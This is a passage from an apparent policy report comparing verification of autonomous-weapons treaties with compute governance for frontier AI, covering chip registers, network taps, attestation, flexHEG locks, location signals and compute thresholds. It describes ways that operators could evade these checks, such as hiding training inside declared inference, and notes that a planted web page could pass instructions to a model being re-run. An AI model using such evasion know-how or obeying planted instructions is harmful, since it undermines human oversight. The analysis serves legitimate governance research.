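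These methods could be useful in a treaty, but in that one a customer checks a company. A company that cuts corners wants to save money, so it has no reason to make a fake that costs more than honest work. A state may not care about the expense, so Shavit's demand is much stricter, requiring resistance to a forger with a larger budget than the original developer.

### Prototypes and measurements

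The hardware is less developed than the methods for re-running. The companies Ulyssean and Amodo built prototypes with physical taps on network cables in 2025 and 2026 respectively. The device that Cankaya and colleagues describe exists as a design and a simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. The gap is less serious than it looks, because the simulation was ordinary Python code and others have built equipment that rewrites traffic at the full speed of such a link.

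Links between the chips are a harder problem. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a splitter takes some of the light from a fibre, and that it is unclear whether the remaining light would need amplification. The note calls for a first demonstration on inference alone.

A simpler device would measure how much data passes and ignore the content. This could distinguish training from use because copies of a model must constantly exchange corrections during training, but each copy can answer customers alone. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the idea on two computers with two A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the computers, while a text model answering questions averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to training, peaking at about 700 kilobytes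 a second. A limit of one megabyte a second therefore separated all the permitted work from training.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to cheat with DiLoCo, a training method in which the computers train separately and compare results only every 500 steps. This reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Even that would take more than a day to send under a hard limit of one megabyte per second, and they conclude that the mechanism withstood the attempt. But better methods of this kind exist, and the test was very small, with only four chips. Honest operators would also need an exception to the limit, because loading a model onto the chips exceeds it.

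Scher and Thiergart had rejected another simple measure, the number of chips working on one task. A state that controls the whole data centre is in effect its only customer and can divide a large training run into small tasks that look harmless.

As a further check, Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre has done, and comparing the total with the work its operator has declared and shown to be repeatable. If that work fell short of the total, the difference would suggest hidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the idea to a single H200, a more recent AI chip. Its data set of current measurements includes training, inference and unrelated programs, as well as short periods of training hidden within work declared as serving customers, which a cheating operator would be likely to try.

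Traffic limits and power meters reveal little about what a model was doing, but they can help a verifier detect undeclared work. Re-running can't do this because it only confirms the work an operator has declared.

### The two kinds of record compared

| | Attacks: Gubrud and Altmann | Training: Shavit | Network traffic: Cankaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device hashes | The console's record of an attack and the weapon's own data | Pieces of the model's weights (the developer hashes the transcript) | The content of all data entering and leaving the data centre |
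| Who holds the data | The state | The developer | The data-centre operator |
| When the prover reveals the data | In an inquiry, months after the attack | After the verifier picks a snapshot, and only inside a trusted cluster | When the verifier challenges a hash, and only inside a verification facility |
| How the verifier tests whether the record is true | Compares video, commands, identities and times | Repeats parts of the training | Repeats the model's answers |
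| What happens with unregistered hardware | It leaves no record, but an armed drone without a glass box is itself a violation | It leaves no record that inspectors will see; a register of chip owners is meant to prevent this | It leaves no record, and the design does not deal with it |

The new idea is in the row on testing. A verifier who doubts a training transcript can rerun the training with the same data and settings and check whether it produces the same weights. Inspectors who doubt the video of an attack can look for contradictions, but they cannot repeat the attack to see whether the drone would have fired without its operator.

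This makes it much harder to lie about training data. A hash cannot expose a staged film of an attack, but a developer that gives its chips false training data ends up with a different model, because the chips train on that data. To deceive the verifier, the developer has to train on one set of data and then find another that appears to lead to the same weights. Nobody has proved that this is infeasible, but it is far harder than staging a film.

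Repetition works less well when a model uses the internet. Harack and colleagues warn that their approach is not sufficient by itself in such cases, because the model can send and receive data through outside tools. A network device could record a web page that the model read, and the verification facility could show the model the same page again. But if the operator had set up that page to pass instructions to the model, the repetition would still succeed.

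## Hardware as indicator, recorder and enforcer

The phrase "hardware-based verification" covers three jobs that researchers have proposed for hardware: indicating what a machine could do, recording what it has done, and enforcing limits on it. A lorry has a part for each. Its engine size indicates how fast it could go, its tachograph records how fast it went, and its speed limiter keeps it from exceeding a set speed. The glass box on a drone and the snapshot firmware on an AI chip are both recorders.

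In a vehicle, the engine is an indicator that an inspector can judge by looking at it. The tachograph is a recorder, which is useful only if the driver cannot tamper with it. The speed limiter is an enforcer. It also has to resist tampering, and it limits the driver even when there is a good reason to speed. States would probably find indicators the easiest of the three to accept and enforcers the hardest.

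### AI chips as a sign of an autonomous weapon

Mittelsteadt suggested in 2021 that states unwilling to show their software could let inspectors look for AI chips instead. An inspector would open a drone and check whether the subsystem that releases weapons contains an AI chip or connects to one elsewhere. If it does neither, AI probably does not control that subsystem. Looking at a circuit board reveals few design secrets compared with reading code, so states might let inspectors examine a whole weapon this way.

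The argument depends on the speed of AI chips. Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and an ordinary processor does only a few of these multiplications at a time. An AI chip does many at once, rounds numbers more coarsely to save time, and keeps its memory close to the circuits that use it. Mittelsteadt expected that anyone who paid millions for an autonomous weapon would want these advantages, and cited a McKinsey forecast that specialised chips would soon make up 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems.

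The weakness of relying on hardware is that a small drone can run AI on an ordinary processor. Suppose that recognising a vehicle takes 5 billion operations per image and the drone checks ten images a second. The drone needs 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, which a laptop processor can manage. The data-centre chip in the earlier training example runs at 20,000 times that rate.

Mittelsteadt answered that a weapon too slow to be a real threat may not matter much to regulators. That was more persuasive in 2021 than it is now that Russia and Ukraine have fielded millions of small, cheap drones.

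The presence of an AI chip has also become harder to interpret. Mittelsteadt warned that inspectors would need a reliable way to tell AI chips from other chips, and chip makers have since built AI circuits into many ordinary phone and laptop processors. An inspector who finds one of these processors in a drone learns very little, because the builder may have chosen it for its price or its video compression. Mittelsteadt called checking for AI chips a blunt method and thought it best as a first pass to decide which weapons need a closer look. That still seems right for large aircraft.

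### Counting chips in data centres

For frontier AI, the indicator is the number of chips. A processor running at 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, which is enough for the drone, would need more than six million years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. A developer would need about 10,000 data-centre chips to finish within a month, or about 1,000 to finish within ten months. The absence of chips is therefore real evidence that no such run took place, whereas the absence of an AI chip from a small drone shows almost nothing.

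The supply chain also helps, because only a few companies design the leading AI chips and very few factories can make them. An inspectorate could therefore begin its checks at the factory, which is impossible for the ordinary processors that go into small drones.

Shavit's scheme relies on a register of chip owners. Each chip has its own number, which the factory reports, and each change of owner is recorded. Inspectors pick numbers at random and ask the owners to produce the chips. Suppose a state has 100,000 registered chips and has moved 3,000 of them to a hidden hall. If inspectors ask to see 100, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. The owner may have an innocent explanation for one missing chip, but not for many.

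A register can't account for chips sold before it existed or for undeclared factories. Baker and colleagues would look for these with satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They also limit their report to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which is roughly the scale at which counting chips works.

Even a perfect count shows only what a state could do. The two data halls in the earlier example would have identical entries in the register, so a verifier needs a recorder to tell them apart.

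### Listening to a drone's processor

Mittelsteadt's radiation sensor is a recorder that would raise an alarm when a drone ran unfamiliar software, without touching the drone's computer. The evidence for it was a study, *IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019), that detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time, but on machines much simpler than a large drone's computer.

Their method has two stages. A clean device first runs its program many times with different inputs, while a receiver records the radiation. Software cuts the recording into very short overlapping slices and keeps one example of each kind, which gives a dictionary of normal behaviour. Later, the software tries to rebuild each new signal from slices in the dictionary. It raises an alarm if

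(1/*L*) Σ (*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)² > *T*

where *x*ₙ is the signal received, *y*ₙ the closest reconstruction, *L* the number of measurements in the stretch and *T* the limit. The idea is that software the device has never run before will produce a signal that the dictionary cannot imitate.

Khan and colleagues tried this on three small test programs, with an antenna one to three metres away. They added an attack to 424 of about 2,000 runs. Their main score, above 99.5 per cent, is the chance that an infected run looks stranger than a clean one, which differs slightly from the share of attacks detected. They also tested controllers for a syringe pump, a soldering iron and a robotic arm, with 25 clean and 25 infected signals for each. The method detected every attack on these controllers, including one that added two lines of code, and raised no false alarms.

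That last result is encouraging for arms control, since the step from remote to autonomous control might be just as small. However, most of the attacks on the test programs either encrypted the victim's data or flooded a network with traffic. Only 22 of the 424 attacks changed the program itself, as a cheating state would. These were also the hardest to find. For one program, catching all of them meant accepting false alarms in up to 12 per cent of clean runs.

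The study left out much of what a drone would add:

- Size: the dictionary has to cover most of the routes through a program, and a program with just twenty nested yes-or-no choices has more than a million. Khan and colleagues name this as an important limitation.
- Hardware: the three controllers used a chip that runs at 16 megahertz, far slower than a phone's. Processors with several cores were left for future work.
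- Noise: in heavy interference, which jamming could cause, the score fell to 67 per cent, where pure guessing would get 50.
- AI: none of the programs was a neural network.

The lack of neural networks may be the most serious gap. Khan and colleagues explain that the radiation they measure depends mainly on the sequence of instructions the processor runs. Two networks of the same shape run almost the same instructions whatever their weights are. A state could perhaps replace the weights of a permitted navigation network with those of a network that picks targets, and the sensor might not detect the change, though nobody appears to have tested this.

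The power meters proposed for data centres work on a similar principle, but the similarity is weak evidence that anyone borrowed the idea from weapons verification. Khan and colleagues review a long line of earlier work in computer security, including a system that checked mobile phones for spyware by measuring how fast the battery drained. Both proposals could easily have come from that work.

### Chips that vouch for themselves

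A chip can also produce an attestation, which is a signed statement about the code or model it is running. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) explains that attestation adds evidence that the model the operator names produced the output, and that it did so on unmodified hardware. A log can hold the operator's account of what an AI system did, but it cannot show either of these things.

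In Sokolov's protocol, the verifier first sends the machine a new random number. The machine combines this number with a hash of the logged result and a measurement of the model, then signs the combination with a key stored in a security chip. The signature shows which machine made the statement, and the random number shows that the statement isn't a copy of an old one. Sokolov tested the protocol on a software imitation of a security chip, which shows that the steps work together but not that any real chip would keep its key safe.

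Baker and colleagues want AI chips to sign certificates of this kind for all their work. A certificate might show that a model was produced from particular code and data, or that a particular model gave a particular answer. The verifier would then not have to repeat parts of the training, because the chip that did the work would have certified it. Developers have already released a limited version as open-source software.

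The certificates can't be trusted unless the chip keeps the private key from the owner and has secure boot, a feature that lets it start only with approved system software. Without secure boot, the owner could install software that signs false statements. Secure boot might also make the records complete, since the approved software could write a certificate for every job and prevent the owner from skipping any.

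All this puts a lot of weight on the chip's defences against its owner. Engineers distinguish tamper-proof hardware, which resists interference, from tamper-evident hardware, which only shows that interference has taken place. Tamper-evident hardware is easier to build, but inspectors have to visit and look for the signs. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips, or of the next generation, are robust enough for either purpose:

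- Researchers working alone on small budgets have defeated the security features of leading companies' chips. In features of this kind from Intel and AMD, 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 alone, by Intel's count.
- Security can cost speed and delay a release, and customers pay for speed.
- Companies can repair some flaws with new firmware but usually not flaws in the hardware itself, so one discovery could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.
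- The verifier may not trust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it.

Who made the chip matters differently for weapons and data centres. A state that builds its own drones could design them to give false attestations from the start. Most data centre operators buy their chips from another company, which has less reason to help them cheat. But if that company is American and the agreement is between the United States and China, both sides have reason to be suspicious. China, for example, might fear that the chip has hidden functions, and would probably not accept the company's assurance that American data centres comply.

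Baker and colleagues suggest publishing chip designs, then scanning finished chips to see whether they match. They list reliable comparison as an unsolved problem.

### Moving the recorder outside

A verifier can avoid some of these difficulties by putting the recorder in a separate device. An AI chip has to be fast, and its maker brings out a new version every year or two. A recorder can be slow and simple, so both sides have a better chance of understanding it completely. Baker and colleagues describe one layer of verification inside the chip and two outside it:

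| Layer | What it observes | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Code, models and data | The fullest view of the chip's work | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Some versions work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Some versions work with existing chips | A verifier also needs trusted chips to repeat declared work |

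Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. Baker and colleagues would combine several so that a flaw in one doesn't ruin the whole system. They expect a determined state could get around all three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Both sides still need to trust a separate recorder. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network device to contain no processor that both have to trust. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months and that the parts would cost a fairly modest sum.

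Gubrud and Altmann chose much the same arrangement for weapons in 2013 with their glass box. Engineers have general reasons to prefer a simple recorder that the operator does not control, such as the tachograph, so the later designers may well have reached the arrangement independently.

### Chips that refuse forbidden work

A recorder helps only if the verifier knows that the chip exists. Baker and colleagues point out that certificates do not address undeclared data centres. An enforcer could help there, because a chip that blocks forbidden work would block it whether or not the data centre had been declared.

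The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues introduced it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a three-part study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a sealed, tamper-proof box that holds each powerful AI chip and a small processor, which monitors every instruction and data transfer. The processor could count operations, check a model's design or limit the size of its training data. It could also, without revealing the chip's work, prove to outsiders that the chip had followed the rules.

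Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call the supervisor a guarantee processor and the box a secure enclosure. In one version, an interlock on the chip's data connections lets the supervisor block traffic as well as watch it. Manufacturers could build these parts into new chips or add them to existing ones. Baker and colleagues count flexHEGs among the network taps. The same box can both record and enforce, and a treaty could allow it to observe traffic but not block it.

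Licensing is a simpler form of enforcement. It could work like this:

1. The verifier signs a licence that allows one particular chip to perform a fixed number of operations.
2. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
3. Before the count reaches zero, the owner asks for a new licence and hands over the chip's certificates.
4. If the work was permitted, the verifier signs again. If not, the chip slows down until it is useless for large projects.

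Smaller licences limit misuse more tightly but need renewing more often. At the speed and efficiency in the earlier example, a licence for 10²¹ operations lasts one chip about 29 days. But 10,000 chips with one such licence each could perform 10²⁵ operations, so their owner could finish the forbidden run before the first renewal. Licences for 10²⁰ operations would limit the owner to a tenth of that run before renewal. The chips would then need new licences about every three days, and a delay of less than a week at the licensing office could stop a compliant data centre.

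*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends working on licensing and "fixed sets" in parallel with flexHEGs. Fixed sets limit which other chips a chip can exchange data with at high speed, to stop someone from joining many small, permitted batches of chips into one large cluster.

The verifier would still need a register even with these locks. Baker and colleagues note that it would have to find the chip factories, to make sure that every new chip had a lock, and perhaps also find the older clusters whose chips had none.

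### Who can switch the machine off

Armed forces are unlikely to accept a weapon that somebody else can switch off. If a drone needed a new licence every week, an opponent with influence over the licensing body could ground a whole fleet by delaying a few signatures. A spy who stole the signing key, or a hacker who took the licensing office offline, might do the same. An enemy who knew when the licences expired could attack at that moment. Longer licences would reduce these dangers, but a state could then fight most of a short war in breach of the treaty before its licences expired.

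The objection is mainly to foreign control of the lock. Gubrud and Altmann's own scheme includes a small enforcer, since a weapon will not work without its physical keys. But the operator and the commander hold those keys, so the treaty organisation cannot disable any weapon.

Enforcement through hardware is easier to imagine for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons, because a pause in a data centre is less dangerous than a drone failing in combat. But armed forces and intelligence agencies also use frontier models, and they would want exemptions for their own data centres, which would be good places to hide a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues accept that an adversary could exploit a built-in lock, and discuss two ways to reduce that risk.

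One option is to require several parties to approve any shutdown. If three of five states had to agree, two rivals could not cut off a third country by themselves. But the rule would also protect a real violator among the five if two of the others sided with it.

The other is to let the verifier see licences but not refuse them. The state would authorise a few of its own chips to grant licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The state could keep backups of these chips in secure places in case of sabotage. A chip in an undeclared hall would still need a licence, and the request would reveal that the chip was in use. This turns the enforcer back into a recorder, which cannot stop a violation. But governments seem much more likely to consent to it, and it keeps the main advantage of a lock over an ordinary certificate.

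### Chip security in late 2026

The systems in use by the end of 2026 were much more modest than any of this and mostly showed where chips were. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* described flexHEGs as still conceptual in 2025. Confidential Computing, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other, was more developed. Several chip designers had or planned versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute had used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the existing versions.

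Physical inspection is the exception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and does not allow continuous monitoring of a site. The paper cites Brundage and colleagues, who consider the most demanding kind of audit not yet feasible. Such an audit would combine short-notice visits with attestation, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

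Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. It covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time, a small share of those Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to face questions in Congress about advanced chips reaching China.

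In this report's terms, Fleet Intelligence is a partial chip register with a location check. It does not show which models the chips train. It also depends on customers using it honestly, which smugglers have no reason to do. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

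The Chip Security Act would go further and require some kind of check on exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. In November, Congress was considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, and none of the three had become law. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this.

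The bill's toughest option is a location signal from the chip. One way to make such a signal hard to fake is to time it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* the time until the reply. A reply after four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the server. A cheater can delay a reply and make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from a different machine, so even this simple check relies on the tamper protection that Baker and colleagues consider weak.

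However, Congress may not require location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The definition includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic audits at the customer's site would satisfy it. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text does not require the audits to be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, because an owner who knows the date of a visit can bring missing chips back for the day, and the sampling calculation for the register works only if the owner has no time to do that.

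## Regulating use or regulating capability

Inspectors who could find every chip and every drone would still need a rule to apply. The rule can forbid a state from having, building or deploying something, or from using it in a particular way.

| Kind of rule | Example for armed drones | Example for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | No state may own a drone that can attack without a human command | No one may keep a large cluster of AI chips outside a declared site |
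| Development | No state may build or test such a drone | No one may train a model above a compute threshold |
| Deployment | No state may issue such a drone to its forces | No developer may offer an untested model to customers |
| Use | A person must order each attack | No one may run a model to help design a nerve agent |

Rules on possession and development limit capability, meaning what a state could do, while rules on use limit only what it does with that capability. A state breaks a rule on possession for as long as it has the forbidden thing, even if nobody ever uses it, but it breaks a rule on use only when it carries out the forbidden act.

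### How the weapons debate turned to use

The treaty that Gubrud and Altmann outlined in 2013 would have contained all four kinds of rule. States would promise not to develop, test, produce, stockpile, deploy, transfer or use weapons that select and attack targets autonomously. Whenever they used force through a robotic weapon, they would also have to ensure that an accountable human had selected the target and decided to attack. Gubrud and Altmann worked out a detailed way of checking only this last duty, so inspectors would mostly look at evidence of use, even though the treaty would also ban the capability.

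Commanders must hold fire if they lack the information to tell combatants from civilians, and operators must refuse to use a weapon if they do not have firm control over what it attacks. Neither can use the machine's limitations as an excuse afterwards.

A rule on use can also depend on circumstances. Gubrud and Altmann would let some defensive systems fire by themselves at incoming missiles and artillery shells when people would react too slowly. The system would have to be under human supervision and protect a place or vehicle with people in it, and it could never attack people autonomously. This exception would be hard to write into a rule on capability, because a gun that can shoot down a missile by itself may also be able to fire at people.

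"Meaningful human control" became the usual name for what such a duty demands. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. The phrase shifts attention from what the weapon can do to what the person knows and decides. In 2019 the member states of the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles that took a similar approach without using the phrase. Under these principles, humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not binding and do not ban any weapon.

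Laura Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, compares the debate over autonomous weapons with earlier treaties. States have based prohibitions on a weapon's physical description (cluster munitions), on a function (mines that go off when a person comes near), on an effect (lasers that blind permanently) or on a use (dropping incendiary weapons from aircraft where civilians are concentrated). For autonomous weapons, more and more states favour a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some weapons and uses and restrict the rest, for instance by limiting the types of target or the area and duration of an attack. Bruun suggests that arms control may be about to regulate, perhaps for the first time, how people make decisions instead of a specific technology.

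However, Bruun considers functions the most promising basis for the prohibitions. An inspector would have to look for a forbidden function in the weapon's software, which is difficult. Limits on area and duration are easier to check, because an attack in the wrong place leaves evidence. So the weapons debate has moved towards rules on use without giving up rules on capability.

### The argument for regulating use, and its cost

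The reasoning behind the move is roughly this:

1. Inspectors cannot reliably tell whether a weapon is able to attack autonomously, because only its software would show it.
2. An attack leaves evidence, and a state can preserve enough of it to show whether a person gave the order.
3. A treaty should rely on rules whose violation the other parties can detect.
4. So a treaty should regulate each attack, not the weapon's abilities.

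The most doubtful step is the demand that violations of a rule be detectable. Like the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, a ban on developing autonomous weapons might restrain engineers, officials and exporters even if no inspector could check compliance. Gubrud and Altmann seem to have thought so, since they kept the ban on development in their treaty and expected it to set a norm and delay an arms race.

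Regulating use also has drawbacks, because inspectors can find a violation only after the harm, and the forbidden capability stays ready for a crisis. Suppose a state has 500 remotely operated drones with a hidden autonomous mode. For ten years a person orders every attack, and the records that inspectors check accurately show this. Then a war begins, the enemy jams the radio links, and with no warning from the records, the state switches on the hidden mode in all 500 drones on the same day.

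What remains is deterrence. A state that only weighs gains against losses will obey the rule if

*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that others discover the violation, *S* the penalty the state would then suffer, and *G* what it gains by cheating. A delay does little harm as long as the penalty stays the same. A state that sends autonomous drones into a border skirmish may still face sanctions a year later. But if the violation decides a war, there may be nobody left who can punish the winner. *S* then falls towards zero, and the rule fails even if discovery is certain.

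Gubrud and Altmann accepted a limit of this kind. They thought their measures were sufficient for a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people and nonstrategic military targets, but wrote that states might need stronger and more specific measures for issues of strategic concern.

### Why one forbidden model may be too many

Many proposals for frontier AI address dangers of that strategic kind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to the most dangerous AI development. They define superintelligence as AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think it could permanently disempower humanity and plausibly cause its extinction, in which case nobody could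 punish the first violation.

They therefore want states to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, states have to control inference as well as training, and Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive. A model that could automate much of AI research might also find more efficient algorithms, which would undermine any limit on hardware. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) reaches a similar view from the history of arms control, writing that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

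A rule on deployment would also often come too late, because developers can use their models before releasing them. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese press report on data that Anthropic published in December 2026, describes three unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the best model available to customers.

The strength of this objection to rules on use depends on the danger. If a model helps criminals commit thousands of separate frauds, each does limited damage, and a state that detects the early ones can act before the rest. Rules on use could then work about as well as they do for drones. The case for stopping development is much stronger where a single act could cause irreversible harm, and experts disagree about how likely that is. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction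 would be unacceptable.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement sets its limits by the number of operations in a training run:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, it bans training altogether, apart from exceptions that the treaty's technical body may grant for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a state has to report the run beforehand, with all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
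- Below 10²², developers need no approval.
- It also bans anyone from modifying a finished model with more than 10²³ operations. This is mainly meant for models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. Many of these are freely available, so states cannot stop people from running them, but could still prevent large modifications.

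The draft adds a rule on possession. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips could perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily, but crossing the upper one would be impractical.

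Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They limit the number of operations used in training instead, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they call computing resources an "available proxy". Since nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, they set the threshold for the ban slightly below the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. They cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and note that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of vaguer language.

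Other proposed thresholds vary by a factor of ten thousand. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares proposals of 10²¹ operations from Miotti and Wasil, 10²³ from Bilge, 10²⁴ from Trager and others, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI.

A low threshold leaves a wider margin of safety but gives inspectors less time. The 10,000 chips in the earlier training example need 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, just under three days to reach 10²⁴ and about four minutes to reach 10²¹. Checks that catch a run within a month of its end, as in Shavit's example, would be far too slow for the MIRI draft, which relies instead on continuous monitoring at every large cluster.

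A cap on training also leaves states with a capability they could use in a crisis. The draft lets states keep their chips, so a state with 100,000 of them could leave the agreement and complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this concern but hope that close monitoring and a willingness to enforce the agreement will be enough. If states instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI services that the draft tries to preserve.

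### How well compute stands for capability

A compute threshold limits capability only as long as more capable models need more compute. MIRI's *Summary* of earlier work on verification calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy". Baker pointed out that better algorithms weaken this proxy.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. After *n* years, a run of *C* operations would produce a model as capable as one that took 3ⁿ × *C* operations at the start. A run of 10²² operations would therefore match an original run of 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years, because 3⁴·² is roughly 100. The draft would not require approval for the 10²² run, which sixteen H100s could finish in about a week.

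Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore lets its technical body lower the thresholds and bans research into better ways of training general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But without the restriction, the thresholds would have to fall until they covered consumer computers.

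In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that many had taken far fewer and that people often overestimate the figure.

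backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and wondered whether unmonitored clusters might already be dangerous. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the largest may have used more.

A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of these models. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ is a hundred times lower and would have caught any model that exceeded it. Large runs still need many chips, since 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 chips about 290 days. But a run of 10²⁵ would need only 1,000 chips for the same time, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether states could find a hidden data centre of that size.

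The overestimates are also a problem. If outsiders misjudged how much compute went into some of the world's best-known models, a verifier cannot infer compute from a model's performance and will need records from the chips.

One alternative is to measure the model instead of the effort put into it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. A developer could not use a better algorithm to avoid such a limit, because the algorithm would lower the loss too. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could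 keep its model's loss above the limit and put more effort into that stage.

### Rules on running models and spending compute

Rules on training cannot prevent some kinds of misuse. A security team and a criminal may ask a model the same question about a weakness in a bank's software, and the model cannot tell them apart. Harack and colleagues use a similar example to show that states cannot impose a rule at the training stage if it requires a model to behave differently in different contexts. They think rules on training can shape the industry more powerfully than rules on use, but are too blunt to solve every problem.

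Rules on inference can take context into account, but they apply to many more events. MIRI notes that many policy goals may require monitoring every copy of a model in use, which might be feasible if a few secure data centres held all the copies. Harack and colleagues warn that checking inference as it happens may be impossible at scale. In that case, a verifier would check sealed logs later and discover violations after the harm, as with the records of drone attacks.

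A state can also regulate the use of chips instead of the use of models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to slow AI development by limiting the share of computing time that companies spend on research into more capable models. In their example, this share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. Companies would log every job with its chip hours, type and user, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. The proposal also requires a definition of which research counts as improving capabilities, and companies would have good reason to dispute it.

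Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives some support for this kind of limit. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's AI research. Tadepalli argues that the company probably also increased the computing power available for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The model behind the calculation is

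progress ∝ *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *K*⁰·⁴⁵

where *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *K* is research compute. If a company cut its research compute from 66 to 20 per cent of its chips and labour stayed the same, progress in software would fall to about 58 per cent of its former rate. This would be a clear slowdown but nothing like a halt. The effect might be larger in practice, because AI researchers also run on chips.

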